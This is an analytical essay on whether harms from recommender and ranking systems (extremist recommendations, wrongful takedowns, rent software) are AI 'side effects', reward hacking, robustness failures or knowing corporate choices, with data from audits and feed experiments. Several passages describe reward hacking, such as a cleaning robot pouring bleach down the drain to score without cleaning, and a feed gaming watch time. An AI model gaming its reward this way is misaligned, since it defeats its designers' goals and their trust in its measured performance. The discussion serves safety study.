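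Two assumptions limit what the theorem can show about companies. First, it assumes a fixed objective, whereas companies changed their metrics in the clickbait case. Second, the utility that falls is that of the principal, the person or company the robot works for. If a landlord doesn't care how much money tenants have left after paying rent, that money is not one of the landlord's attributes, and the theorem doesn't predict that the landlord will regret the outcome. U could instead stand for the welfare of everyone affected, and the mathematics would still work. But the harm might then occur even though the objective was exactly what the company wanted and no designer made a mistake. Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that companies do sometimes impose such harms knowingly.

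### What the label would add

If the same mechanism causes these harms, a remedy that works in one industry might work in another, as Amodei and colleagues hoped when they proposed studying side effects in general. Calling the harms side effects would also draw attention to the objective rather than to individual bad outputs. A platform that treats each harmful video as an isolated error will remove the video but keep the objective that led its system to recommend it.

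This is close to how Stray and colleagues describe current practice. Designers notice a bad category of content, such as clickbait, train a classifier on examples that people have labeled, and use it to adjust the rankings. They address problems one at a time, often after the problems are widespread, and start with the ones they and their friends encounter. The classifiers also make mistakes. Stray and colleagues note that software for detecting toxic comments can misclassify them in ways that are biased by race and gender. Some wrongful removals may therefore come from attempts to fix an earlier side effect, so these harms may not all have the same origin.

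Calling these harms side effects is most useful for predicting how they will change as the system improves. A harm caused by an omission from the objective should get worse with stronger optimization, as it does in the table after (5, 5), while a harm caused by poor data or mistakes should shrink as engineers improve the system.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some support from user experiments and simulations. Users tended to click on items that were near the top of a list or matched their politics, and those with more extreme views engaged more actively. When the ranking rewarded active engagement, these users had more influence over what became popular, so extreme items moved up and moderate users began to click on them too. Personalization had the strongest effect on polarization.

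These results only partly test the prediction. The prediction is about pursuing the same objective more effectively, but the researchers changed the objective by varying how much the ranking rewarded engagement. They measured clicks, which may not reflect anyone's beliefs. The mechanism is also simpler than Russell's, because extreme content can spread this way without the system making anyone more predictable.

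### From omission to harm

Omitting something from an objective doesn't by itself endanger it. A feed's objective omits the weather as well as users' well-being, but optimizing the feed doesn't affect the weather. In the worked example, the harm depends on the assumption that e + w = 10. If engagement could rise to 10 while well-being stayed at 8, the true value would rise from 4.24 to 5.99, even though the objective would still omit well-being. The two might even rise together, for instance if people spend more time on a feed because it is good for them. So anyone who calls a harm a side effect must show that the system gained on its objective at the expense of the thing harmed.

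*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states more exactly what Russell's argument requires. A system that maximizes a user's clicks over some period has an incentive to change the user's opinions only if the content it selects influences those opinions and the changed opinions influence the clicks its objective counts. If the objective counted only the next click, for example, the system would gain nothing from slowly changing the user's politics. The paper proposes removing the second influence by rewarding the system for the clicks it would expect given the user's original opinions. In practice, that prediction would have to exclude any effect of the changed opinions.

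A system without this incentive could still change people's opinions by accident, which would be quite close to the vase example. Russell's version is less similar, because his recommender scores better when the user changes, while the robot scores better because of the shorter route and not the broken vase. The harm is then a means of scoring well rather than something the objective merely leaves out.

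A causal claim also needs a comparison, and the answer can depend on which comparison is used. Carvalho built a simulated society in which people repeatedly play a game with their neighbors and either cooperate or cheat. A player whose neighbor cheats may ask the recommender for a new one, so a recommender that introduces people to cheats will get more requests. The number of requests represents engagement, and the share of cooperators represents the good of society. Recommenders trained to maximize requests generally left few cooperators, but in a society of 30 people, about half still cooperated.

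Carvalho also ran larger simulations with 1,000 people, using simple rules in place of trained recommenders. About 52% of people ended up cooperating under the rule representing a well-aligned recommender, and 6% under the rule representing an engagement maximizer. Without a recommender, people found new neighbors through their existing ones, and nobody cooperated at the end. So the engagement rule was very harmful compared with a better recommender, but not compared with having no recommender. Critics of engagement metrics usually have the first comparison in mind, while the baseline Amodei and colleagues suggested, in which the robot stands still, corresponds to the second.

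Real platforms are harder to analyze. Smith and colleagues cite a model in which social influence polarizes an online community without an algorithm, and other studies in which personalization alone is enough to cause polarization. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues call the evidence on social media and polarization mixed, and point out that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from those of what users create, look for and share across several platforms. An objective that omits polarization is consistent with all of these possibilities.

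The trade-off is easier to see with rents, because a landlord's extra dollar comes from a tenant. If rent software raises revenue by raising rents, it harms tenants almost automatically, but it is less clear whether anyone made a mistake. For a spam filter at a given accuracy, lowering the removal threshold catches more spam but also takes down more lawful posts. A more accurate filter can improve on both, so the trade-off is not fixed as it is in e + w = 10. The filter's training objective may also count wrongful removals as errors rather than omit them.

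### A wider definition

The wider definition from Saisubramanian and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. Because it covers any undesired effect, nobody has to show that a gap in the objective caused the harm. They classify side effects by seven properties:

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car misses a construction worker's hand signals |
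| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting can fix a marked wall, but nothing restores a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles, so the car will splash someone |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes a box over rugs often dirties them if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time |
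| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot detects a scratch but has no information that scratches are bad |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | Seagulls in the street stop a car that avoids all obstacles |

The paper's examples are mostly physical, and it leaves recommenders to future research, noting that their effects on health or cognition may not be immediate. But several of the properties apply to recommenders too. A platform can restore a deleted post more easily than it can reverse someone's radicalization, and a system that records only clicks cannot observe radicalization.

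This definition covers several kinds of harm that the 2016 text excludes or leaves in doubt. It includes harm from ignorance or unfamiliar conditions, so the removal of the Auschwitz museum's posts would qualify even if poor training fully explained it. It also includes harm that people know about and accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues focus on effects discovered after deployment, but they acknowledge that developers could anticipate some of them and that users may keep a system after learning that a side effect is unavoidable. Higher rents could therefore qualify even if a company expected them, though not if they were the intended effect. The definition also includes harms that stop the system from doing its job, as with the car and the seagulls.

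Because this label is broad enough to cover both the seagulls and the vase, engineers can't use it to predict whether stronger optimization will reduce a harm or increase it. The label also doesn't imply a misaligned proxy, so someone who uses it to count the removal of the museum's posts as a side effect can't then cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to explain the removal, or to predict that a more powerful filter would remove more of them.

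## Two rival descriptions: a different technical failure, or no accident at all

The main alternatives to calling these harms side effects are that they are a different kind of technical failure, in which a company measures its goal badly or a model makes mistakes, or that they are not accidents at all, because the companies know about the harm and profit anyway. The 2016 paper gives some support to the technical alternative, since its example closest to a modern feed, a feedback loop in online advertising, appears under reward hacking.

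### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that version to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

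Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. Bleach use was a fair measure of work done when the robot was just cleaning. Once bleach use earns the reward, the easiest way for the robot to score is to pour bleach down the drain without cleaning the office.

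The researchers Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize:

- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal only roughly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** strong optimization leads to unusual conditions, where the old correlation no longer holds.
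- **Causal:** the measure and the goal used to rise together, but raising the measure does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** other people game the measure.

The bleach robot is mainly a causal case, because bleach in the drain cleans nothing.

Goodhart's law is not always reliable. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Among options that score above a very high threshold m, G then averages about three-quarters of m, so a company that keeps raising the score keeps getting more of what it wants. The measure does become nearly useless for choosing among the top options, because its correlation with the goal among them falls toward zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

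In the "strong" case, extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, G, and tend to occur when G is low. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy, and the average value of G falls toward its minimum. It is hard to know which case describes watch time, because in practice nobody can observe either G or the discrepancy directly. Even the strong case is a failure at the task itself, because G is whatever the designer wanted, and nothing in the equation represents bystanders unless the designer cared about them.

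### The advertising feedback loop

For the advertising example, Amodei and colleagues drew on *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the system that placed ads on Bing's search results pages. The basic version of such a system scores each ad for each position on the page by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. An ad with a bid of $2 and a 5% chance of a click scores 10 cents, and one with a bid of $1 and an 8% chance scores 8 cents. The system chooses the layout with the highest total score. Users notice some positions more than others, so the layout affects which ads they click, and those clicks become training data for later versions.

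In the version Amodei and colleagues describe, the system shows popular ads in larger type. Suppose two ads are equally useful, and 5% of users click on either one in small type and 10% in large type. The loop could then run as follows:

1. Both ads start in small type. In the first 100 showings, ad A happens to get six clicks and ad B four.
2. The system treats clicks as a sign of usefulness and puts A in large type.
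3. In the next 100 showings, A gets about ten clicks and B about five.
4. A now looks twice as good as B, so it keeps the large type.

An ad that was slightly lucky at first now has a permanent advantage. The designer wanted clicks to measure which ads were useful, but they now mostly reflect which ad the system made bigger. Amodei and colleagues call this a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal breaks down because part of the objective amplifies itself.

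Better modeling could break this loop. The system Bottou and colleagues describe estimates a separate click probability for each position, and a similar estimate for each type size would show that A and B do equally well under the same conditions. But clicks still wouldn't be the same as usefulness. Some advertisers write deceptive ads that attract many clicks and send users to spam sites, and a system that predicted clicks perfectly would give those ads high scores. The advertising example therefore combines a mistake in learning with a mistake in measurement, and perfect learning would correct only the first.

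A more accurate model doesn't even guarantee more revenue. In an example from Bing's data, Bottou and colleagues reason that a more accurate model would probably give lower estimates for ads in the second position on commercial searches. The system would then move some of those ads to a less visible part of the page, which would likely reduce clicks and revenue.

Recommenders can have similar loops. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes one in which recommendations shape users' behavior, that behavior shapes the training data, and the data shapes the next recommendations, so popular items become more dominant. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this loop with Amazon purchase records and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Their simulated users sometimes followed recommendations, and the recommender periodically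 retrained on the results. The variety of what each user consumed fell over time with every type of recommender tested, and demand often became more concentrated on popular items.

The recommendations may not explain all of that decline. How often users followed them mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had less effect on how that variety changed. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from generally popular items and another 40% from their own past favorites, which could narrow their choices anyway. Popularity loops are also not always harmful. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that they can bring a good item to more people, but that it is hard to tell quality from popularity that the system itself created. Such a loop explains why popular items stay popular, but not why those items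 would be extremist.

### Bad measures and outside damage

One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine a perfect measure of the task and ask whether the harm would remain. The vase robot would still break the vase, because its score already measures delivery of the box accurately and breaking the vase doesn't affect whether the box arrives. The bleach robot, whose current score measures cleaning badly, would go back to cleaning.

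One event can be both. The bleach that the robot pours away might poison a stream, and the objective leaves out the stream too. With a perfect measure of cleanliness, the robot would use only as much bleach as it needed, which would do the stream less harm. But that bleach would still end up in the water, and the damage it did would be purely a side effect.

The same test works on a feed that uses watch time to measure how much viewers value its videos. If a viewer watches for hours and regrets it, the measure has failed. If a viewer sincerely values extremist videos and later threatens people, the measure is accurate and the harm to those people is a side effect. Both descriptions apply to a viewer who regrets the hours and also harasses a neighbor because of the videos.

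However, whether the harm counts as reward hacking depends on what the feed's designers wanted it to do. If they wanted to inform the public, watch time was a poor measure of that, and most of the harm looks like reward hacking. If they wanted people to keep watching, watch time measured exactly that, so there was nothing to hack. Outsiders may have only the company's public statements as evidence, and a company has good reason to say it wanted to inform the public.

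### A sound objective and a mistaken model

Another possibility is a robustness failure, in which the objective was right but the model misjudged the situation. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the cleaning robot, which has never seen a pet, finds one in an office and tries to wash it with soap. They want a system in this position to perform well most of the time and to recognize when it is performing badly.

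That recognition matters because people often check only the cases where a model reports low confidence. A medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with high confidence won't flag it for a doctor, and a spam filter that misclassifies a lawful post with high confidence may not send it to a moderator. Such mistakes can continue for a long time without anyone at the company noticing, even though everyone there would agree that they were mistakes.

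This description suits content removal better than the other two harms. If a filter's training already counts wrongful removals as errors, the objective doesn't omit them, and the filter needs better examples. A feed could recommend an extremist video by mistake to someone who doesn't want it, but the usual worry is about viewers who do watch such videos, and the model predicted their behavior correctly. The description is least convincing for rents, since a program that merely misjudged the market would presumably set some rents too low and others too high.

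### How much the technical distinction matters

Someone who prefers the side-effect label can reply that Amodei and colleagues put both side effects and reward hacking under wrong objective functions. They also expect easy-to-evaluate approximations of an objective to make both problems worse. The theory overlaps too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected attributes supports the side-effect reading, and Majka and El-Mhamdi include it among earlier efforts to formalize Goodhart's law.

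This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the harms are reward hacking, since a company that learns its objective is wrong has learned something important whether it calls the problem reward hacking or a negative side effect. But the answer doesn't rebut the description of the harms as robustness failures, because those can occur even with a correct objective.

Whether the problem is a bad measure or outside damage also affects who has a reason to fix it. A bad measure usually hurts the company that uses it. Amodei and colleagues note that companies can catch badly broken advertising loops in testing or replace them when results are poor, with only a temporary loss of revenue. Bottou and colleagues explain that too many irrelevant ads teach users to ignore ads or drive them to competing sites. Search companies therefore included terms for user satisfaction and relevance in their scores.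 They would have had less commercial reason to do so if the ads had annoyed only people who never used the search engine.

### When the company knows

Raji and Dobbe question whether "accident" is the right word. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first presented at a workshop in 2020, they took three of the 2016 paper's five problems, matched each with real cases, and examined what the definitions missed. For dangerous exploration, they chose fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. Uber's managers could review test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. For objectives that take a lot of time or money to check, they chose IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital had spent $62 million. The system relied on guidelines and journal articles because it had no access to patient records.

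Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released subscribers' records to the contestants, researchers found a way to identify people in the data, and a class action followed. More accurate recommendations were good for Netflix, but the data release threatened its subscribers' privacy. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a reward can benefit whoever builds and deploys a system while being inherently harmful to another group. They add that those with power over a system choose its priorities, sometimes in "knowing direct opposition" to the interests of people with less influence.

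Raji and Dobbe also doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without a legal threat. US law protects video records unusually strictly, and Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest after the lawsuit. They write that screen addiction carries less legal risk and has had little effect on companies' decisions.

The Netflix case supports part of this argument. The contest score measured accuracy but not privacy, and a better recommender would not have protected anyone. But people at Netflix released the data, so the harm did not come from a system pursuing its objective. The records were meant to be anonymous, and researchers showed that they weren't only after the release, so Netflix may not have expected the harm at first. If so, the case is a better example of a company learning about a problem than of one that knew from the start.

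Raji and Dobbe also want "side effect" to include harms from making AI, such as poorly paid data labeling, face images collected without consent and the energy that training uses. These harms are real, but most occur before the system does anything, so they fall outside the 2016 definition. Raji and Dobbe picked their cases to match a definition, so the cases can show that the definition misses something, but not how often companies knowingly accept a harm.

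### Companies with no reason to care

Kulynych and colleagues argue more systematically in *POTs*, giving several reasons why a provider might not prevent its software's negative externalities. It may not know what the people affected need, it may know but be unable to afford a solution, or it may have no incentive to care. Only the last reason supports the view that the harms aren't accidents. Kulynych and colleagues expect externalities to be larger in that case than when a well-meaning company merely lacks information.

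An invented example shows why. A navigation company decides how many cars per minute, t, to send through a small town. The company's benefit is 12t − t², and each car does 4 units of harm to residents.

| Company | What it maximizes | Cars per minute | Cost to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning and fully informed | 12t − t² − 4t | 4 | 16 |
| Well-meaning, but thinks each car costs residents 3 | 12t − t² − 3t | 4.5 | 18 |
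| Indifferent to residents | 12t − t² | 6 | 24 |

The misinformed company imposes a cost 2 higher than the fully informed company does, and the indifferent company imposes a cost 8 higher. Better information about the residents would correct the misinformed company's decision, but the indifferent company would still send six cars.

Kulynych and colleagues' own example is Leonia, New Jersey, a town next to a busy approach to New York City. The navigation app Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia that the town briefly closed its streets to outside traffic, which turned out to be illegal. The researchers therefore looked for solutions that don't depend on Waze. They had to guess how Waze chooses routes, and in their model, drivers start cutting through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. Making the right streets take 75% longer to drive could keep drivers out until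 the highway slowed to about 19.

The residents of Leonia fit the side-effect description well, since the app looks for fast routes and they happen to live along them. Uber's drivers fit it less well. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, a related paper, describes Uber as matching drivers and riders so as to maximize its profit and minimize wages. If so, the objective includes wages as a cost to reduce, and low pay is closer to an intended result than to a side effect. Kulynych and colleagues use "externality" for both cases, as well as for wrongful copyright takedowns and manipulation by YouTube's recommendations.

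The same related paper objects to describing these harms as accidents. It argues that safety researchers assume companies will fix their objectives once they have the right tools, and overlook the possibility that a company chose a harmful objective on purpose. It cites a lawsuit that accused Facebook of exaggerating how long people watched videos, by as much as 900%, to sell more advertising. The worry is that such a company can avoid blame by calling the problem a machine learning accident.

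### Side effects and externalities

A defender of the label can point to Amodei and colleagues' 2016 remark that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. They add that, ideally, a system would understand everyone else it affects and avoid harming their interests. Raji and Dobbe themselves describe their point about harmful rewards as complementary to the view of side effects as externalities.

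The remark does show that harm to outsiders belongs in the concept. But if side effects are just externalities, it isn't clear why anyone needs a separate term, since economists have long studied externalities and have remedies for them. *Rethinking Optimization* mentions taxes that bring private costs into line with social costs, caps on emissions and tradable permits. A regulator can use any of these without knowing what a company's objective function contains. The economic term is also too broad to help anyone choose between the technical descriptions. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* applies it to reward hacking, failures under new conditions and mass data collection.

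Side effects and externalities differ, though. If a robot breaks its owner's vase, the owner bears the loss, so there is a side effect but no externality. Smoke from a factory is an externality whether or not the factory uses any software. Other cases depend on the definition. *Rethinking Optimization* limits externalities to effects on third parties outside a market transaction. That includes someone attacked by a radicalized viewer, but arguably not the viewer, who uses the service, or a tenant, who signs the lease. The wider definition covers anyone outside the decision, so it includes the viewer and the tenant too.

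Calling a harm a side effect adds a claim about how it occurs, namely that a particular quantity is missing from a particular objective and that including it would change what the system does. In the town example, engineers could subtract 4 per car from the objective, or the government could tax the company 4 per car. Either change would reduce traffic to four cars a minute. But an indifferent company has no reason to make the engineering change unless forced, while the tax works on any company that wants to make money.

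So the 2016 remark doesn't reduce the concept to an economic one, but it also can't show that these harms are accidents, because companies can impose externalities knowingly.

### Does the label expire?

Philosophers have long distinguished between harm that people want and harm that they merely expect. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped motivate the act, and obliquely intentional if the person only foresaw that it was likely. Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel saw no danger to the king, the death was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag but knew he was as likely to hit the king, it was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king to rob him, it was directly intentional, even though the death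 was only a means to the robbery.

This helps separate two things critics may mean when they say a company profits from harm. The company might earn just as much if the harm disappeared, in which case it is like Tyrrel aiming at the stag, or it might need the harm, for example because compulsive users see more ads, which makes it more like the robber. It is clearly wrong to call the harm a side effect only in the second case.

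In moral philosophy, a side effect can be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a pilot who bombs a military target and knows that civilians will die. Their deaths are a side effect because the pilot doesn't intend them. The doctrine sometimes permits causing such a harm as a side effect when causing it as a means to the same end would be wrong. But the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimize the harm and look for better alternatives. A company that learned of a harm and did nothing about it could therefore be to blame even if the harm was a side effect in this sense.

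Ordinary usage is less consistent. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable program and doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference were the same in both versions. A second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, gave a similar result. If people who label incidents judge the same way, their views on intent may partly reflect how much they dislike the outcome.

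Suppose a company launches a feed without suspecting any harm, learns two years later that some users are worse off, and changes nothing. The objective and the harm to each new user stay the same. If an accident must be unexpected, the early harms were accidents and the later ones are not. If it only has to be unintended, all of them can count, unless the company starts to rely on the harm. The objective originally left out the harm because nobody had thought of including it, but now it does so because somebody has decided against including it.

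A label that expired at that point would be hard to apply, because companies don't usually learn about a harm all at once. An engineer may suspect it years before a study finds evidence, and executives may dispute the study. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health with addictive services, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed the next month, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). Whatever the companies knew when they designed the services, they now know about the allegation, but they can still deny that it is true.

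The intent fields in incident databases have the same problem, since an outcome that was unexpected at the start of an incident may be expected by the end. Databases would be more informative if they recorded separately what the objective omitted and when the company learned of the harm. The omission would then stay on record even after the company could no longer claim ignorance.

### Where the three views part

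| Point of disagreement | Negative side effect | Different technical failure | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the objective omitted | The thing that came to harm | Part of the goal itself (reward hacking), or nothing relevant (robustness) | Perhaps the harm, but by choice; or nothing, if the harm was part of the plan |
| What caused the harm | Pursuing an incomplete objective | A measure that stopped tracking the goal, or a model's misjudgment | A business decision that the system carried out |
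| What the company knew | It did not intend the harm; on the stricter reading, it did not expect it | It thought that the measure or the model was working | It expected the harm and went ahead |
| What better learning would fix | Nothing, and it might make the harm worse | Most of a robustness failure, but little reward hacking | Nothing |

These points need different evidence. Engineers can see the effect of better learning only if they improve the model while keeping the objective fixed. Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company knew.

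Experiments on a system can distinguish a side effect from a robustness failure, but they can't distinguish a side effect from a harm that the company knowingly accepted, because the software could be identical in those two cases. Internal documents could settle that question, but a memo proving that executives knew about a harm would not prove that the system caused it.

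## Recommendation and radicalization: does optimizing for engagement cause the harm?

In early 2023, Twitter's engagement-based feed showed users more political hostility than a feed sorted by date, and a week of extra hostile posts can make people feel colder toward the other party. There is much less evidence that recommendations turn ordinary users into extremists. No experiment has detected this effect, and the events described in incident records 89 and 263 have other plausible explanations.

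These claims are separate. A study can show that a feed favors hostile posts without showing that anyone who read them changed their mind, and people can come to dislike the other party without getting involved in an extremist movement.

### How a feed is ranked

A platform has far too many posts to evaluate each one for every user, so the software works in stages:

1. A fast model selects a small set of candidates from everything available.
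2. A second model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top.
4. What the user then does becomes training data for the next version of the models.

Platforms differ in the actions they predict. According to *How over is it?* (Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), YouTube uses signs of engagement, such as clicks, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and dislikes. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

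Twitter published its ranking code and weights that month. In the example below, the system ranks two posts, a photo of a friend's new dog and an insult aimed at supporters of the other party. The weights are Twitter's, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
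| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| "Show less," mute or block | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.158** | | **0.419** |

The insult gets fewer than half as many likes but scores more than twice as high, almost entirely because people reply to it. (The table omits five other terms, for actions such as watching half of a video.) According to the notes that came with the code, engineers originally chose weights that would make each action contribute about equally on average, so rare actions got large ones. They later adjusted the weights to improve the platform's metrics. The weights therefore don't mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as valuable as a like.

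Complaints also lower a post's score. If one reader in 1,000 reported the insult instead of one in 5,000, its score would fall to 0.124 and the photo would come first. So the formula includes some harm to readers, but only when they complain. It has no term for how readers feel about their opponents afterward, or for effects on people who never see the post but live among those who do.

Engineers train the prediction model to be accurate, but the weighted score determines what people see, so the score is the objective that matters for the omission condition. Stray and colleagues point out in their 2022 synthesis that it is hard to do without something like this score. Their example is a rule against false news, which doesn't determine which true stories a news recommender should select.

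### Do feeds show more divisive material?

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, an early audit of the site's recommendations, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, with comments from nearly six million users. People who commented on moderately right-wing channels were more likely to comment later on more extreme "alt-right" channels. YouTube's recommendations also linked the milder channels to alt-right ones, but the audit found no direct recommendations from mainstream media channels to alt-right ones.

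This pattern could arise because recommendations drew people toward extremism or because people with a growing interest in extremism looked for it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that an audit like this can't distinguish between the two explanations or measure how the videos affect anyone's beliefs.

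Papadamou and colleagues studied videos related to incels, an online community of "involuntary celibates" whose ideology researchers have linked to several mass murders. They simulated a viewer who starts with an unrelated video shared on Reddit and clicks on recommendations at random. The viewer had a 6.3% chance of encountering an incel-related video within five clicks. A viewer who had just watched two such videos had a 9.4% chance of encountering another within three clicks. If the chance is the same at every click, these are about 1.3% and 3.2% per click.

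The simulated viewer clicked at random, unlike real people, and had no viewing history, so the recommendations weren't personalized. Incel-related videos were also more likely to turn up in the first two to four clicks than later, which doesn't look much like a "rabbit hole" in which each video leads to something more extreme. Other audits disagree about whether YouTube generally steers viewers toward radical content. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favored mainstream and politically neutral content over radical content, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024).

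Studies of actual viewers suggest that extremist channels mostly reach people who already want them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group with strong racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing. They often subscribed to these channels or followed links from other websites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. However, Liu and colleagues point out that a recommendation may have led to the subscription.

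Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what people would have watched if they had followed YouTube's recommendations instead of making their own choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, they had bots watch the same videos as a real user. One bot then kept copying the user, while the others followed recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the user chose, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers.

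These findings are strong evidence that YouTube's recommender doesn't now push most people toward extremes, but they don't show what it did earlier. YouTube changed its recommendations in January 2019 to reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, and both the 2020 browsing data and the bot experiment came after that. The viewers in records 89 and 263 did most of their watching before the change.

Twitter's engagement-based feed did favor hostile content. For two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in that feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which feed it came from. Hostility toward a political group was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the engagement-based feed, and anger was 0.47 higher. Among political tweets, anger was 0.75 higher,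 a large difference. The users' choices of whom to follow don't alone explain the result, because the comparison feed contained only accounts they followed.

Users rated tweets in the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. So it held people's attention partly with political tweets they said they didn't want, which makes engagement look like a bad measure of what users value.

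A second analysis comes close to testing whether the harm would remain under a perfect measure of what users want. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

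This suggests that both technical descriptions are partly right. The insults that users disliked result from a failure of measurement, and a better measure removes them. The insults that users liked remain under the better measure, and if they do harm, it falls largely on other people, as with a side effect. But the analysis was exploratory and the pool of tweets was tiny. Engagement-based ranking had picked about half of the pool, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to prefer.

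The evidence on Facebook is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. According to a summary by George Washington University's IDDP, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Facebook's algorithm was therefore showing users more uncivil content, but less political and untrustworthy content, than a chronological feed would have. Whether it made the feed "more divisive" depends on which of these one counts.

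### Do feeds change attitudes?

Experiments can answer this better than audits, because researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds. Guess and colleagues also surveyed their participants' attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and controlled what it recommended.

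| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram, up to three months | More than 20,000 on each platform | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X, one week | 727 | 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X, one week | 529 | 2.48 degrees colder |
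| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided or more extreme videos, YouTube copy, 15 to 30 minutes | 8,883 in four studies | No substantial effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X, seven weeks | 1,206 | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on issues; no change in hostility between parties |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X, seven weeks | 3,759 | None detected |

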